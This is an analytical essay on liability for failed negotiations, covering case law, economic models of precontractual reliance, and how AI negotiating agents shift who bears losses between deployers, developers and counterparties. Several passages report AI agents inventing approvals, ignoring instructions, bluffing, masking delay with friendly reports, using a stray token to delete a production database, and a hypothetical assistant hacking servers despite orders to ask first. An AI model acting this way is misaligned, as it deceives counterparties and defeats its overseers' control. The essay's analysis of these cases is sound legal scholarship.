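A counterparty with a letter of intent may recover only its reliance losses, not its lost profits. In *White Winston Select Asset Funds, LLC v. Good Times Restaurants, Inc.* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the owner of a burger chain had agreed to negotiate its sale in good faith, then raised the price just before signing. The would-be buyer estimated its expectation loss at around $18 million and its reliance loss at about $5 million. The letter named a price but described it as not binding. Judge Stephanos Bibas predicted that Delaware's highest court would put such letters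 in a new category, Type III, for which only reliance damages are available. He reasoned that without any agreed terms, nobody could calculate the profit on the final deal.

Even a Type II agreement does not guarantee expectation damages. Postbit asked for them too, but its evidence consisted largely of hopes for the technology, including the other company's statement that it would "change the world". The Delaware Court of Chancery found that evidence insufficient.

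According to Sullivan & Cromwell, New York limits damages to reliance loss when a party breaks an agreement to negotiate, but a federal court has found that Illinois law may allow more. Weil's *Beware the Type II Preliminary Agreement* notes that the dissenting judge in the 2015 SIGA decision thought PharmAthene would have lost its claim to profits in New York.

California also allows only reliance loss. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins U.S.A.* (2002), Baskin Robbins had abandoned talks about selling Kevin Copeland an ice cream factory and buying what he made there. The California Court of Appeal accepted that a party can sue over a broken contract to negotiate, but Copeland received nothing because he claimed only lost profits and disclaimed reliance loss. The court left open whether reliance loss includes missed opportunities, so a Californian supplier might get 90,000 or 130,000.

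Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier had signed a letter that fixed price, quantity and delivery and required them to negotiate the warranties in good faith. If the manufacturer cancelled the product because nobody wanted it, it probably didn't act in bad faith, and the supplier would get nothing even in Delaware. If the manufacturer would have signed the final contract but instead had its agent demand a 20% price cut once the moulds were finished, the supplier could get 240,000 in Delaware but no more than 130,000 in New York.

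A Dutch court could award the supplier its lost profit of 240,000 even without a signed letter. Under *Plas v. Valburg*, a party may owe lost profit if it breaks off negotiations when it is no longer free to do so. If the manufacturer withdrew at the earlier stage, when it would owe only costs, the supplier would recover 90,000. In *CBB v. JPO*, the court called for restraint in awarding lost profit, so the 240,000 is possible but not a safe prediction. It would be more likely if the parties had already agreed on the price and the manufacturer withdrew only to use a cheaper rival.

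Australian estoppel is also hard to predict. The Mahers, who demolished a building for a tenant that never signed, received damages based on the lease they had expected. In later cases, judges of Australia's High Court have sometimes stressed undoing the harm and sometimes started from what the claimant expected to receive, particularly where money could not easily undo what the claimant had done. Invoices make the supplier's harm fairly easy to measure, which supports an award of 130,000.

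A claimant can occasionally do better without a contract than with one. *The Missing Elements of Contract Damages* (Engler and Heyman, 2012) contrasts *Hoffman v. Red Owl* with a case in which the boxer Jack Dempsey broke a contract to fight. The promoter claimed all his costs, but the court allowed only those he had incurred after the contract was made. Under that rule, if the manufacturer had signed after the moulds were finished and then backed out, a supplier that could not prove its lost profit might recover nothing for them. In *Anglia Television v. Reed* (1972), however, England's Court of Appeal allowed a broadcaster to recover money it had spent before hiring an actor who then withdrew.

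### Changing the message

If the agent had written only "we are very interested", the supplier would recover nothing in almost every regime. The message contains no promise and is probably true, and no sensible supplier would spend 120,000 because of it. Even if it was false, because the manufacturer had already chosen another supplier and wanted a second quotation to bargain with, it would justify only modest spending. The supplier might recover the cost of preparing its quotation and travelling to meetings, but not the cost of the moulds.

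A supplier that knew a manager still had to approve the order also usually recovers nothing, because it took a risk it understood. A recent Delaware dispute shows how hard it is to claim profits when both sides know that a step remains. In a brief published by the Delaware Courts, Summit Healthcare argued that it had a Type II agreement even though the deal would not bind anyone until it was signed. It wanted the court to order completion or award expectation damages. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment against it in *Summit Healthcare Operating Partnership, L.P. v. Best Years, LLC* (2026).

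But the supplier's knowledge would matter much less if the agent wrote "the manager has approved it, start tooling" when no manager had. The Texas family also knew that their loan needed approval, and they recovered because the loan officer told them it had been approved. An English supplier could base its claim on a false statement of fact, so the claim could rise from nothing to 130,000 if the supplier also proved carelessness and a duty of care.

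If the agent had also lied in the tooling message by writing "Another supplier will start tomorrow if you don't," the court would ask what the supplier would have done without the lie. If it would have waited for a signature and taken the other order in the meantime, its loss is 130,000. If it would have waited but kept its factory free for this job, it would have refused the other order anyway, so its loss is 90,000.

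Damages can be higher for fraud than for negligence. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted in the South Dakota decision *Steineke v. Delzer*, courts award the lost bargain against a deliberate defrauder to make the deception unprofitable, but do not do so for negligence. The supplier is still unlikely to recover 240,000 this way, because there would have been no contract even without the lie. If a dishonest person was behind the lie, the more important effects are that an English court would not reduce the damages for the supplier's carelessness and an American jury might add punitive damages.

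### Stopping the loss from growing

Most legal systems refuse to compensate a loss that the claimant could reasonably have avoided, a rule that common-law lawyers call mitigation. The supplier must therefore deduct the 30,000 from its claim even if it throws the moulds away. If it could easily have filled the empty production slot with a job that earned 25,000, its reliance loss falls to 105,000 and its expectation loss to 215,000. But it can usually add the reasonable cost of limiting the damage, such as a broker's fee for selling the moulds.

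Suppose the supplier has finished the tooling when the agent writes, "Management is reviewing the product." Without asking what this means, the supplier spends another 60,000 on printed packaging that it would have needed for the contract and cannot use for anything else. This raises its reliance loss to 190,000 and its expectation loss to 300,000. A court would probably still award no more than 130,000 for reliance or 240,000 for expectation, because the supplier had a clear warning before it bought the packaging.

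If the supplier had asked about the review and the agent had replied "keep going", the extra 60,000 would be much easier to recover. If the agent's answer fell between a clear warning and a clear reassurance, a German court could divide the extra loss under section 254 of the Civil Code. An equal split would bring the award to 160,000. French courts recognise no general duty to mitigate, so a French manufacturer would have to argue that the supplier's own fault contributed to the loss.

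When a supplier uses its own AI agent, the agent may receive the warning while the supplier's purchasing software keeps buying. A court would probably ask when the supplier should reasonably have stopped, and a time-stamped message in the supplier's system makes it hard to argue for a date after the message arrived. A supplier can protect itself by setting its software to suspend further purchases when any message casts doubt on the order, until an employee has checked with the manufacturer.

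## Which rule gives both sides the right incentives?

A court awards damages after talks fail, but the prospect of damages affects what both sides do beforehand. A supplier that expects to recover its tooling costs will start sooner, and a manufacturer that expects to pay for them will check more carefully what its agent writes. Economists therefore ask whether a rule leads people to spend early when the spending is worth the risk, and to wait when it isn't.

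*Precontractual Reliance* (Ben-Shahar and Bebchuk, 2001) models this choice formally. A buyer and a seller open talks, and either may then spend money that makes the deal more valuable but is largely wasted if the deal falls through. They bargain over the price only after this spending.

### Half the gain for all the cost

Suppose a manufacturer would pay up to 300 for parts that a supplier can make for 200. If the two are equally good at bargaining, they settle on a price of 250 and each gains 50. The supplier could spend 60 on preparation before anyone signs, which would cut its remaining costs from 200 to 100 and leave the two sides 40 better off together.

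If the law imposes no liability, the supplier will not prepare. Once it has spent the 60, it is better off selling at any price above its remaining costs of 100, and the manufacturer knows this. They bargain between 100 and 300 and settle on 200. After both costs, the supplier keeps 40, which is less than the 50 it would have made by waiting. Economists call this the hold-up problem, because the supplier paid for all of the preparation but got only half of the saving.

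Now suppose the manufacturer must repay the whole 60 if the talks fail. The supplier can walk away at no loss, so it will not accept less than 160. The manufacturer would pay up to 360, because walking away would cost it 60. They settle on 260, and the supplier makes 100. The manufacturer pays no compensation because the parties reach a deal, but the threat of paying it has changed the price.

The same threat also encourages wasteful preparation. If spending 60 on preparation would save only 40, preparing leaves the two sides a combined 20 worse off. With full reimbursement, they would bargain between 220 and 360 and settle on 290. The supplier would make 70, so it would prepare anyway.

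If the manufacturer has to repay only half, the supplier makes the right choice in both cases. When the preparation saves 100, the parties bargain between 130 and 330, and the supplier makes 70. When the preparation saves 40, they bargain between 190 and 330, and the supplier makes 40, so it does better to wait.

| Supplier's profit if the manufacturer must repay | No preparation | 60 spent to save 100 | 60 spent to save 40 |
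|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All of it | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Half of it | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| *Both sides' combined profit* | *100* | *140* | *80* |

More generally, write R for the early spending, B for what it adds to the deal, s for the spender's share of the gains, and f for the fraction the other side must repay if talks fail. Spending changes the spender's profit by

sB − (1 − f)R

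The parties gain together whenever the benefit B exceeds the spending R. The spender will choose to spend in exactly those cases if its share of the cost equals its share of the benefit, s, so the fraction it can recover should be f = 1 − s. Half is therefore the right fraction only when the parties have equal bargaining power. A supplier that gets just 20% of the gains would refuse to spend 60 to add 100 even if it could recover half, because it would gain 20 and bear 30. To have the right incentives, it would need to be able to recover 80%.

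Ben-Shahar and Bebchuk show that the problem remains even when both sides invest and so both have something to lose. One side's spending encourages the other's only if the two investments make each other more useful. If they are substitutes, each side may spend even less.

### What a court would have to know

The half-and-half rule is one of three intermediate rules in the paper. Each produces the right amount of early spending if the court has the information it needs.

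| Rule | Who pays if talks fail | What the court must know, besides the amounts spent |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for opportunism | A party that insisted on a price which would have left the other with an overall loss, counting what it had already spent | What the deal was worth to the buyer and would have cost the seller |
| Sharing | Each side pays part of the other's spending, whoever caused the failure | How the parties would have divided the gains |
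| Capped liability | Each side repays the other in full, up to the amount it was sensible to spend | What the sensible amount was |

In the example, the first rule stops the manufacturer from offering less than 160, which is the supplier's remaining cost of 100 plus the 60 it has already spent. The parties then bargain between 160 and 300 and agree on 230, the same price as under equal sharing.

The capped rule is less attractive because it can keep people from negotiating at all. Suppose the manufacturer would pay only 200, so there is no deal to make unless the supplier first spends 60 to save 100. Under the capped rule, the manufacturer would get half of the 100 but effectively pay the whole 60, so it would refuse to open talks. With no liability, the supplier would lose 10 and refuse to prepare. Under equal sharing, each side would make 20. Liability for failed talks therefore need not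 discourage people from starting them, contrary to a common objection.

Courts would have trouble applying any of the three rules. Judges can check expenses against invoices, but they rarely know how much a buyer truly valued the deal or how the two companies would have split the profit. English and German courts already divide losses when a claimant was careless, which resembles the sharing rule, but they do so according to blame, which may have nothing to do with bargaining power.

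Ben-Shahar and Bebchuk think the case for liability is stronger once a party has proposed terms or the two sides have reached a preliminary understanding. If a party then goes back on those terms and the talks fail, it would repay what the other side had spent since the proposal or understanding. A court would need to compare the earlier terms with the later demand, and both are usually in writing. The parties could still renegotiate, but a party that threatened to make the other's preparation worthless would risk having to pay for it.

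Under this rule, unlike current common law, a party could owe compensation for withdrawing an offer even after the other side had made a counteroffer. Giacomelli's request for a little more money would therefore not have freed the BMW dealership from possible liability, though he had no known spending to recover.

In the tooling example, suppose the parties had settled the price before the agent wrote "the order is yours, start tooling". If the manufacturer waited for the moulds and then demanded a 20% discount, it would have to compensate the supplier when the talks collapsed. If it cancelled because the product had become unprofitable, it would owe nothing. The paper makes this exception so that suppliers take account of the risk that a deal will turn out badly. A court would have to tell a real change in the market from a pretext. It would also have to spot a party that keeps to the agreed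 price but makes an impossible demand about something else, such as payment dates.

### When the deal may fall through anyway

The basic model assumes that the deal is worth making and that both sides know it. Real suppliers often have to decide before anyone knows. The supplier in the tooling example makes 150,000 if the contract follows and loses 90,000 if it doesn't, and it could have made a safe 40,000 from the other customer. If p is the probability of a contract and the supplier bears its own losses, starting work pays when

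150,000p − 90,000(1 − p) > 40,000

which means that p must be above 54%. Suppose that the manufacturer would also make 150,000 from the contract. For the two together, an early start pays once p is above a third. So if the chance of a contract is 45%, the supplier waits when it should start. If it could recover its whole reliance loss of 130,000, it would end up with 40,000 even after a failure, and would start however small the chance.

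Timing also matters. *When Should an Offer Stick?* (Katz 1996) gives the example of a building contractor who must spend $60,000 to prepare for a job. The job depends on a subcontractor who may turn out to be unavailable. Each week without bad news lowers the risk but also reduces the profit left to earn.

| Start in week | Risk that the job fails | Profit if it succeeds | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
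| 1 | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 15% | $16,000 | $4,600 |
| 3 | 10% | $12,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | 5% | $8,000 | $4,600 |
| 5 | 0% | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Starting in week 3 is best, but whether the contractor does so depends on who will have more bargaining power when they settle the price. If the subcontractor has more, she can wait until he has spent his money and then take the benefit, so he won't start early unless her offer binds her. If the contractor has more, he keeps the benefit anyway and needs no legal protection. A binding offer would then hurt the subcontractor, who would risk having to pay his $60,000 without being able to charge for that risk, so she would say nothing until week 5.

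Katz concludes that the party with the bargaining power at the end of negotiations should normally bear the cost of wasted spending, because that party gets the benefit of early work and so has reason to weigh it against the cost. On this view *Drennan*, the case of the mistaken paving bid, looks doubtful. A contractor who has won the main job can often play subcontractors off against each other, so he has the power and should bear the loss. Katz prefers an earlier decision by Judge Learned Hand, who let a subcontractor withdraw a mistaken bid.

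Differences in information can support the opposite rule. A bidder can recheck its own figures more easily than a contractor can recheck everybody's, and a company knows better than its suppliers how likely it is to change its mind. Richard Craswell, another contracts scholar, has argued that liability for reliance gives people a reason to find out and disclose how likely a deal is before they promise anything. He also thinks that courts can often judge whether a party's early spending was sensible, and that many doctrines already depend on this. Katz is more sceptical because a judge would have to reconstruct how the odds of a deal changed from week to week. He would have courts refuse compensation only for clearly excessive spending.

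When a large manufacturer is buying a custom part, both considerations usually favour making the manufacturer pay, because it knows its own plans and the supplier's moulds are useless to any other buyer. But if the manufacturer needs the parts by June and no other supplier could be ready, the supplier also has power over the manufacturer, and the result of Katz's test is no longer clear.

### Should every serious proposal bind?

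Ben-Shahar (2004) later turned the rule about going back on terms into a general theory in *Contracts without consent*. Under current contract law, liability jumps from almost nothing to the full value of the deal when the parties agree. Ben-Shahar would have it rise gradually as their positions converge. If one party seriously proposed terms, the other could either hold it to those terms or charge it for withdrawing. A court would fill any gaps with the terms most favourable to the party that made the proposal, so withdrawing would cost little after an early, sketchy proposal and much more after a nearly complete one.

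For example, if the manufacturer's agent had offered 900,000 for a batch of parts and left the warranty open, the supplier could insist on a sale at that price with the toughest warranty a buyer could reasonably ask for.

Mann (2004), in *Contracts*, objects that people often withdraw for honest reasons. In his example, a buyer suggests $80 million for a large property, then reads a worrying environmental report the next day and lowers the figure to $70 million. A few days later a major tenant renews its lease, and the buyer raises it again. Neither side would think this improper, but a court would struggle to distinguish it from an attempt to exploit the other's sunk costs. Mann also worries that a company could become liable to every supplier it asks for a quote, and about junior staff who discuss terms without authority to commit their employer.

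*Investment, information, and promissory liability* (Johnston, 2004) argues that the theory solves one problem but leaves another out. Parties negotiate partly to find out whether a deal is worth making, and liability from the first serious message could stop them from starting. It could also tempt people to spend money early just to force a bad contract on someone.

*Mutual assent versus gradual ascent* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) replies that the critics can't be right both that the proposal is a disaster and that existing law already does much the same thing. But each criticism could be true of different messages. A rule that makes the manufacturer pay after "start tooling" adds little to the German or Australian law described earlier, while a rule that gives legal effect to every request for a quote would disrupt ordinary purchasing. The 2001 version of the proposal, which covers only what the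 other side spent, avoids most of that disruption.

### Waiting to see what the other side finds

Sometimes a party causes harm by doing nothing. Schwartz and Scott model two companies that see a promising project but do not yet know which version of it, if any, will make money. The companies sign a preliminary agreement that divides the early work and sets when each must do its part. This work speeds up the project and shows whether it is worth pursuing.

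Each side is then tempted to delay its own spending. Suppose the supplier is to make trial tooling while the manufacturer pays for safety tests. If the manufacturer waits to see the trial parts before testing, it avoids paying for tests when the parts turn out badly. If they turn out well, the manufacturer is in a stronger position to negotiate the final price, because the supplier has already spent its money and the manufacturer has not. A supplier that expects this may never sign.

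If the manufacturer delayed strategically, Schwartz and Scott would let the supplier recover the spending it can prove. If both did their share on time and the project turned out to be unprofitable, each would bear its own costs. An AI agent makes strategic delay easier to hide, because it can keep sending the supplier friendly progress reports while nobody at the manufacturer orders the tests.

Competition may make some of this protection unnecessary. *Regulating Contract Formation*, by Grosskopf and Medina, begins with an example in which four firms must each spend $25,000 to prepare a bid for a building job. Companies routinely make such bids, although the people inviting them almost never promise to repay the cost. Bidders spend the money to beat their rivals, and in a competitive market that incentive can be enough to produce the right amount of preparation without any liability.

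The greater danger may then be too much spending, which is how Grosskopf and Medina read *Hoffman v. Red Owl*. In their view, Hoffman already had plenty of reason to prepare because he was presumably competing with other would-be franchisees, and the award is justified because it discourages companies like Red Owl from encouraging applicants to spend too much. They also want the law to stop a buyer from manipulating a bidder's estimate of its chances, as an agent does when it tells ten suppliers that each is its favourite.

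### What AI agents change

None of these authors had AI agents in mind. The effects below are inferences from their assumptions, and the figures are invented.

The cheapness of an agent's messages makes them less informative. A purchasing manager who takes a supplier to lunch and visits its factory has shown some interest, while an agent can send "you are our first choice" to a thousand companies for almost nothing. Suppose that such assurances lead to a contract 80% of the time when they come from careful deployers and 20% of the time when they come from careless ones, and that a supplier meets equal numbers of both and cannot tell them apart. It will put the chance at 50%. The supplier in the tooling example needs 54%, so it would wait even for the careful deployers, who lose the benefit of early work because of other companies' agents. Liability would help them by making the careless ones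 either pay or keep quiet. (A deployer could also offer to reimburse the supplier, which would set its own messages apart.)

When negotiating takes little effort, a buyer can also negotiate with more suppliers at once. The buyer benefits from seeing more prices, but each additional supplier that prepares in earnest adds to the waste. If preparation costs 5,000 per supplier and only one supplier wins, a buyer that moves from three suppliers to thirty raises the wasted spending from 10,000 to 145,000. A buyer that pays none of this will invite a thirtieth supplier in the hope of saving a few hundred. Suppliers who know how many rivals they have will spend less, so telling them the number would prevent much of the waste without imposing liability.

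Complete logs should make several of the rules easier to apply. They can show when an agent proposed a price, when it went back on it and whether it had asked the supplier to start work, which is most of what a court needs under the 2001 rule. An agent's instructions may also contain the highest price its deployer was willing to pay, which a court could use to apply the rule against opportunism. But deployers would soon learn to write their instructions with a judge in mind, and the most an agent is allowed to offer is not always what the deal is worth to its deployer. The buyer's logs also can't prove that the supplier's spending was sensible or that its other customer would have placed an order.

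The best argument for making deployers pay is the scale of an agent's errors. If an agent conducts 5,000 negotiations a year and gives a false assurance in 1% of them, costing the other side 2,000 each time, the yearly loss is 100,000, or 20 per negotiation. No counterparty will bother to confirm an assurance by phone if the call costs 40 in staff time. The deployer could spend 30,000 a year on a filter that holds back false assurances, but if it bears none of the loss, it has little reason to do so beyond its reputation. Liu's rule-based program suggests that such a filter is realistic.

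This argument calls for a different amount of liability from the one that leads suppliers to prepare sensibly. If the deployer owed half of a 100,000 loss, it would still buy a filter for 30,000 to save itself 50,000. It would not buy one for 60,000, although that filter would prevent the whole loss. Full liability gets the deployer's precautions right but makes suppliers too ready to spend. Half liability corrects the suppliers' spending but leads the deployer to skip some expensive precautions that are worth buying. Katz accepts that no single rule can get every incentive right. A court could come closer by making the deployer pay in full for its agent's errors, but refusing compensation for spending that a sensible supplier would have put off.

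The models also cover only two kinds of withdrawal, opportunism and a response to new facts, and correcting an AI agent's mistake is neither. When a manufacturer refuses to honor a price that its agent misread, it isn't exploiting the supplier's sunk costs, and nothing in the market has changed. The exception for changed circumstances should not cover such a mistake, because excusing the manufacturer would remove its reason to prevent the next one. The answer is less clear when the deployer is a consumer who bought an agent off the shelf. A person haggling over one car cannot test or filter the software, and the dealer may have more experience with such agents.

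### The case against liability

A deployer that must pay whenever someone relies on its agent may stop the agent from saying anything useful, for instance by forbidding every message about the supplier's prospects until the contract is ready to sign. The supplier would lose honest forecasts, such as "we expect to decide on Friday, and you are one of two left," along with false ones. In Katz's example, a contractor who hears nothing until week 5 expects to make $4,000 instead of $4,800. If silence reduces the profit on every deal by a sixth, the total loss could easily exceed the losses from occasional false assurances.

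Ben-Shahar and Bebchuk prove that sharing costs need not discourage negotiation, but they assume that both sides know everything relevant and that the court gets the share right. A deployer that does not trust its own software, or the court, has reason to say less. Many businesses also manage without legal protection. Mann notes that companies in long relationships have their own ways of dealing with opportunism, and that legal liability might undermine them. A regular supplier to a supermarket chain can settle a grievance when negotiating the next order. Someone who makes a one-off deal with an agent using a temporary identity has no such opportunity, so this argument against liability is weakest for those deals.

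Liability could also encourage people to rely on an agent's word for their own gain. In the first table, full reimbursement lets the supplier raise its profit from 50 to 70 through spending that leaves the parties worse off overall. An AI agent trained to maximise profit might find that tactic without anyone suggesting it. It could ask hundreds of buyers' agents whether it should begin preparing, save every encouraging reply, and use the cost of preparing as leverage over the price. Courts can discourage this tactic by compensating only spending that the deployer's agent requested after the parties had settled the main terms, and only up to a figure the supplier disclosed before starting.

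## Can the deployer pass the loss to the developer or an insurer?

Suppose a German court orders the manufacturer to pay the supplier's full reliance loss of 130,000. The AI agent, rather than an employee, wrote "the order is yours, start tooling", so the manufacturer will want the company that sold it the agent to pay. Whether it can recover the loss from that company depends partly on what went wrong.

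| What the agent did | The manufacturer's argument | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a board approval | The software stated something it had no record of | The documentation warned that models do this |
| Asked for work against instructions | It ignored a clear limit | Ordinary software could have blocked the message |
| Bluffed about a rival supplier | Nobody told it to lie | The manufacturer told it to get the best terms |
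| Gave an honest assurance before the manufacturer cancelled the product | None | The software worked properly |

In the last case the developer owes nothing, because the manufacturer changed its mind. The manufacturer would have a reasonable claim if it had told the agent never to request work before both sides signed, and the agent had requested it anyway. We assume those facts from here on.

### What the supply contract allows

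The deployer's contract with the developer usually favours the developer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for business customers, describes typical terms under which the developer supplies the software "as is" and takes no responsibility for its accuracy, reliability or fitness for a purpose. Many contracts also include a term that the customer should not rely on the software's output, which for an agent includes its actions.

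If those clauses don't defeat the customer's claim, it still faces exclusions for "loss of profits" and for "consequential, incidental, indirect, special or punitive damages". A cap then limits any remaining claim, commonly to the fees the customer has paid. If the manufacturer has paid 2,000 a month for a year, it can recover at most 24,000 and bears the other 106,000 itself.

The manufacturer may still be able to recover its loss even if the contract excludes "indirect" losses. English courts have traditionally confined that term to losses that arise from special circumstances. A misled supplier's claim is an ordinary consequence of a negotiating agent's mistake, so it could well count as direct. But according to Clifford Chance, many contracts also exclude third-party claims outright.

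An indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's liability, would be the deployer's ideal remedy. Standard indemnities mostly cover claims that the software infringes intellectual property. Some developers now extend them to what the AI generates, with many qualifications, but they do not normally cover what an agent does. Clifford Chance's examples of what this leaves uncovered include incorrect orders sent to a customer's suppliers, which are similar to the tooling message.

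The law sometimes overrides these terms. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a developer that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach only so far as is reasonable, even against another business. That protection does not apply if English law governs only because the parties chose it. German courts are stricter. They do not let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence, or limit liability for breach of a contract's central obligations to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. Staying within set limits is arguably a central obligation in a contract for negotiating software, so a German court might well refuse to enforce a cap of 24,000.

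But software contracts often name the law of the developer's home state. A manufacturer can therefore owe its supplier compensation under German law but have to pursue its developer under Californian law, where the liability cap is much more likely to be enforceable.

A large customer can ask for better terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests an indemnity for harm from "unauthorized autonomous conduct", which would cover an agent that disobeyed its instructions. The firm expects developers to respond by making human oversight a condition of the contract. If the manufacturer accepts that condition and then lets the agent send messages nobody has read, it may lose the indemnity for the unauthorized messages it wanted covered. The manufacturer also needs a right to the agent's logs, because it may be unable to prove that the agent disobeyed without them.

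Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why neither side wants the risk. Users often can't detect or fix defects in an agent. Developers can't anticipate how users will use it, so they fear risks they can't price. Gabison and Xian conclude that the two should divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable by default. This works for a company big enough to negotiate, but a small business that clicks "accept" gets the developer's terms.

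### Why tort law seldom fills the gap

The manufacturer could try suing the developer for negligence instead, but its loss is purely financial, and courts restrict negligence claims for such losses. Roger Traynor, the judge who wrote *Drennan*, gave the classic American explanation in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). A man whose truck bounced violently lost profits from his haulage business, and he recovered them because the maker had given an express warranty. Traynor explained that the law of defective products alone would not have covered those profits, since a maker should be able to decide by agreement whether it is liable for its customers' business losses. A developer that sells software "as is" has chosen not to be liable for them.

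English law makes an exception for someone who assumes responsibility for a task or a statement, but such an assumption is hard to find when the contract disclaims it. The working group convened by IMDA notes that in Singapore, too, the contracts between the parties can exclude or narrow a duty of care.

The manufacturer could also seek a contribution from the developer under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a party that has paid compensation claim a share from anyone else who was liable for the same damage. The manufacturer would have to show that the developer was itself liable to the supplier, which requires that the developer owed a duty to a company it had probably never heard of.

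Product liability looks more promising at first, because it does not depend on carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

Neither the manufacturer nor the supplier can claim under the product liability directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive concerns damage to natural persons, which excludes companies. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property used only for professional purposes or data used for those purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, so even a private person whose agent wasted their money would have no claim.

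The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims, in October 2025. The directive might not have helped the manufacturer anyway, because it would have let each country decide which losses qualify for compensation. Courts that refuse compensation for pure economic loss could have continued to do so.

American lawyers also argue over whether an AI agent is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is often liable even if it was careful, whereas a service provider is liable only if it was careless. Gabison and Xian think agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous, which would make it harder to sue their developers.

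Treating the developer as a service provider could also help a deployer if it makes the developer the deployer's legal agent, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions must normally compensate its principal. In *Mobley v. Workday*, as described by Frankfurt Kurnit, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a company that supplied screening software to employers, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. A developer that runs negotiations for a manufacturer as a service might likewise be the manufacturer's legal agent, which is also the role proposed for LitAI, the imaginary literary agency. But *Mobley* is about discrimination law, and a contract can limit an agent's duties, as it can most others.

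### Blaming the machine, and blaming each other

Since January 2026, California has barred any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, the bill's supporters included the state's federation of labour unions, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

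The statute stops the manufacturer from defending itself against the supplier by arguing that the agent acted alone, and it stops the developer from using the same defence against the manufacturer. But a defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could argue that the manufacturer's other instructions, such as "get production moving by June", led to the message, or that no one could have expected it. The statute removes a defence but creates no new claim, so the manufacturer still has to overcome the cap and the limits on pure economic loss. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that AB 316 leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

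Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, took a similar view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people because he saw it as a way for companies to avoid liability. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also said that when AI companies had described a system as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told.

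That cannot be true of every case. Liu's benchmark found agents acting without required approval in every model tested. Brinsa describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit written safety rules, but the company had also left the token where the agent could find it.

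The tooling message had the same two causes. The manufacturer told the agent not to request early work, but gave it an email account that let it do so. A court could fairly divide the blame between the developer, for building a model prone to ignoring instructions, and the manufacturer, for relying on instructions alone.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests he would not hold developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company whose tool has lawful uses should be liable for a customer's lawbreaking only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer planned to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

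Other American officials favor more liability for developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts cited in the article say it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be responsible under current law. One Senate bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which has no bearing on failed negotiations. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It could help a deployer in the manufacturer's position only if the harm it covers includes purely financial loss.

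### Losses nobody could foresee

Trahan's draft would replace fault with strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Singapore group compared the two approaches in its May 2026 paper, using a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs a document with her details, but the company that stores it has taken its servers down for maintenance. Alice has told the assistant to ask before doing anything drastic. It reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the servers. The hack prolongs the storage company's downtime and leaks other customers' data.

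Under a fault-based rule, those victims would have to show that someone owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The group listed what each company in the chain could reasonably have done. For example, the developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, and the company selling the assistant could have tested whether it did. The group also considered that the hack might have happened even if every company had taken these steps, in which case nobody would be at fault.

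Strict liability would spare the victims that search. A defined group of companies could share liability, with one paying first and then claiming contributions from the others. Some members liked this because victims would not have to argue over who was to blame. Others worried that open-ended liability would drive companies out of the market, make users careless, and treat a developer with excellent safeguards like one with none. The reply to the last objection was that even a careful developer releases its agent knowing that it is unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping liability or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers.

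The group included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, academics and private practitioners. Most members thought existing common law could deal with many cases, though proving them would be slow and expensive. The group recommended no particular regime and left open who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. It suggested only some factors that might be relevant, such as how clearly each company had disclosed the agent's limits and who profits from its use.

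That gap is smaller for failed negotiations than for midnight hacking. As some members pointed out, the law generally requires only the type of loss to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. Money a supplier wastes by relying on a false assurance is the most predictable loss a negotiating agent can cause, even if the agent came to give that assurance in a strange way.

A pay-first scheme would suit the manufacturer, which has already paid and needs only a right to contributions. If a court held the developer 40% responsible, the manufacturer would recover 52,000, more than twice what the cap allows. Legislators would have to prevent the developer from contracting out of its share, or the cap would apply again.

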